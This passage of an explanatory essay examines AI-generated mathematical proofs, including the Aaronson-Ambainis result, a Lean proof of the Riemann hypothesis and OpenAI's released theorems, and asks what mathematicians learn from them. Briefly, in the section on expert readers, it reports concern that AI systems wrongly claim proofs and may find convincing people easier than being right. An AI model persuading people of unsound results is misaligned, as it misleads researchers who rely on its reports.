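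The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can therefore estimate this chance by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system and had a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. It announced the proof, with a Lean version, on 6 November 2026. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he believed the proof before he understood it, because it had passed Lean's check and other experts had gone through it. He complains that people on social media took the result to mean the end of quantum computing's advantage, which is the sort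 of mistake Lean can't prevent. The result rules out only a kind of speedup that he had never expected to exist.

Four of the experts soon published a simpler account of the proof in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). Its central idea is a certificate, a set of bits that settles the answer whatever the other bits are. In the fractional version, each bit has a weight, and changing the answer requires flipping bits whose weights add up to at least 1. Earlier researchers had shown that polynomials of low degree have small fractional certificates. The new step is an inequality showing that if a yes-or-no function has small certificates for most inputs, one of its bits must be influential. As far as Blanc and colleagues know, nobody had proved this even for ordinary certificates.

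This inequality is a good candidate for machine-unique knowledge that people have since learned. It also fits on one line, unlike AlphaZero's chess concepts, so mathematicians can state it, check it and look for other uses.

The simpler account proves a weaker result. The original guarantees an influence of about $v^{5/2}/d^6$, and Blanc and colleagues get $v^8/d^{12}$. For $v = \tfrac14$ and $d = 10$, ignoring constants, these bounds are about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$. They chose the weaker bound to bring out the main ideas. PSI's system had improved its own result twice, so in this case the stronger theorem still came from the system.

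Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) reused part of the argument in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had spent four months on a different approach with ChatGPT's help. They wanted to take a question that has an answer for only some strings of bits, discard a few of those strings, and extend the remaining question to one that has an answer for every string and is easy for an ordinary computer. A special case of the new inequality gave them the one ingredient they lacked. They proved this special case themselves, and their whole argument takes only a few pages, compared with 60 for the original. Their main theorem also applies to a more general measure of difficulty than the number of quantum readings.

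This is the clearest evidence of learning among the four results because Huffstutler and colleagues used a step from one argument in another. Someone can agree with each line of a proof without being able to do that. However, both arguments prove the same conjecture, and the disclosure leaves it unclear how much ChatGPT contributed to the final version.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. It implies a limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper.

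The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its shared library Mathlib confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as Mathlib already stated it. This is about as good an answer to Buzzard's first question as possible, because the statement didn't come from the people who wanted to prove it. People therefore know that the hypothesis is true, which is valuable in itself. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming it, and those theorems no longer need the assumption.

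Hardly anyone can yet explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true, though Alpöge presumably knows the outline. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. But Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that on 25 November the proof still lacked a complete human explanation. According to Torres, Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years.

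Part of the reason is its length. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The factor can be large because people leave out so much. Alpöge said written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. That is at most 68 lines of code for each written page, so putting the proof into words barely shortened it. Someone reading one line of the code per second, without sleeping, would need 197 days.

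### Early and expert readers

The people who have described what they learned from these proofs were unusually well prepared. Blanc and colleagues had proved a special case of the Aaronson–Ambainis prediction in August, and PSI showed them the full proof before announcing it. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine, to check the unit distance proof because he knew the number theory involved. Most mathematicians would have learned less from the same proofs, or would have needed much longer to learn as much.

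These readers also wrote within days or weeks, and nobody measured what they could do before and after. Tao, Blanc and colleagues all had help from AI models as they worked, so it is hard to separate what they understood from what the models supplied. The cases are also all successes, and Wood points out that one correct proof doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for models to convince people than to be right.

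Gowers's hints suggest a way to test what a proof adds to the answer. The next time a model refutes a well-known conjecture, researchers could tell one group of specialists only that the conjecture is false, give a second group the proof as well, and set both groups the same related problems. If Wood is right about the value of knowing where to look, the first group should do nearly as well as the second.

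### Proof and understanding

Fortune (2026) quotes Buzzard's view that understanding something means being able to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could reproduce the result from the idea. By that standard, a theorem is unfinished if no human has followed its proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results. When Aaronson (2026) wrote about them the next day in *The Mathocalypse*, hardly any human had understood any of them. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for much of her career. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help", and called its main construction "alien craziness".

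Yet she did get help from OpenAI's model Astra. When she asked what one part of the construction was supposed to achieve, it assembled an answer from claims scattered through the paper. She also suspects that a more natural proof may exist. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026), a computer scientist who studied how people understand programs, suggests more generally that a baffling proof may have an equivalent that is easier to follow. He proposes searching for it by shortening the proof. A program could replace long passages with concepts mathematicians already know, and define a new concept wherever the same pattern recurs.

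This seems promising for the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis, but shorter isn't always clearer. The Jacobian counterexample fits on a line or two, but Tao needed several pages to make sense of it. Letovsky allows that there may be criteria besides size.

De Moura argues that formal proofs are easier to read than ordinary mathematical writing, since a reader can click on any term to see its definition, and that AI can explain them in words. Those explanations need their own check. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The result came with a written proof and a Lean proof that did not correspond, so Lean's approval of one was no evidence that the other was correct. Lean's approval wouldn't cover a chatbot's summary of a Lean proof either, and readers would have to follow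 the summary for themselves.

Models can also help people find problems in proofs. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had already been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of Vakil's post, people using AI models had reported problems in the draft.

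There is little reason to think that people can't study machine proofs as they study any others, at least when the proofs are short enough to read, but there are too few people to read them. It took four specialists to write the account of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, and Aaronson wonders when anyone will have time to digest the rest.

Mathematicians also learn by trying to solve problems, and a finished proof can't replace what they learn that way. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes about a question in quantum information that he took up as a graduate student. He proved part of the answer in 2016 and always meant to return to the rest, which OpenAI's AI has now proved. He says that working on the question taught him a lot of mathematics and showed him that he could solve hard problems.
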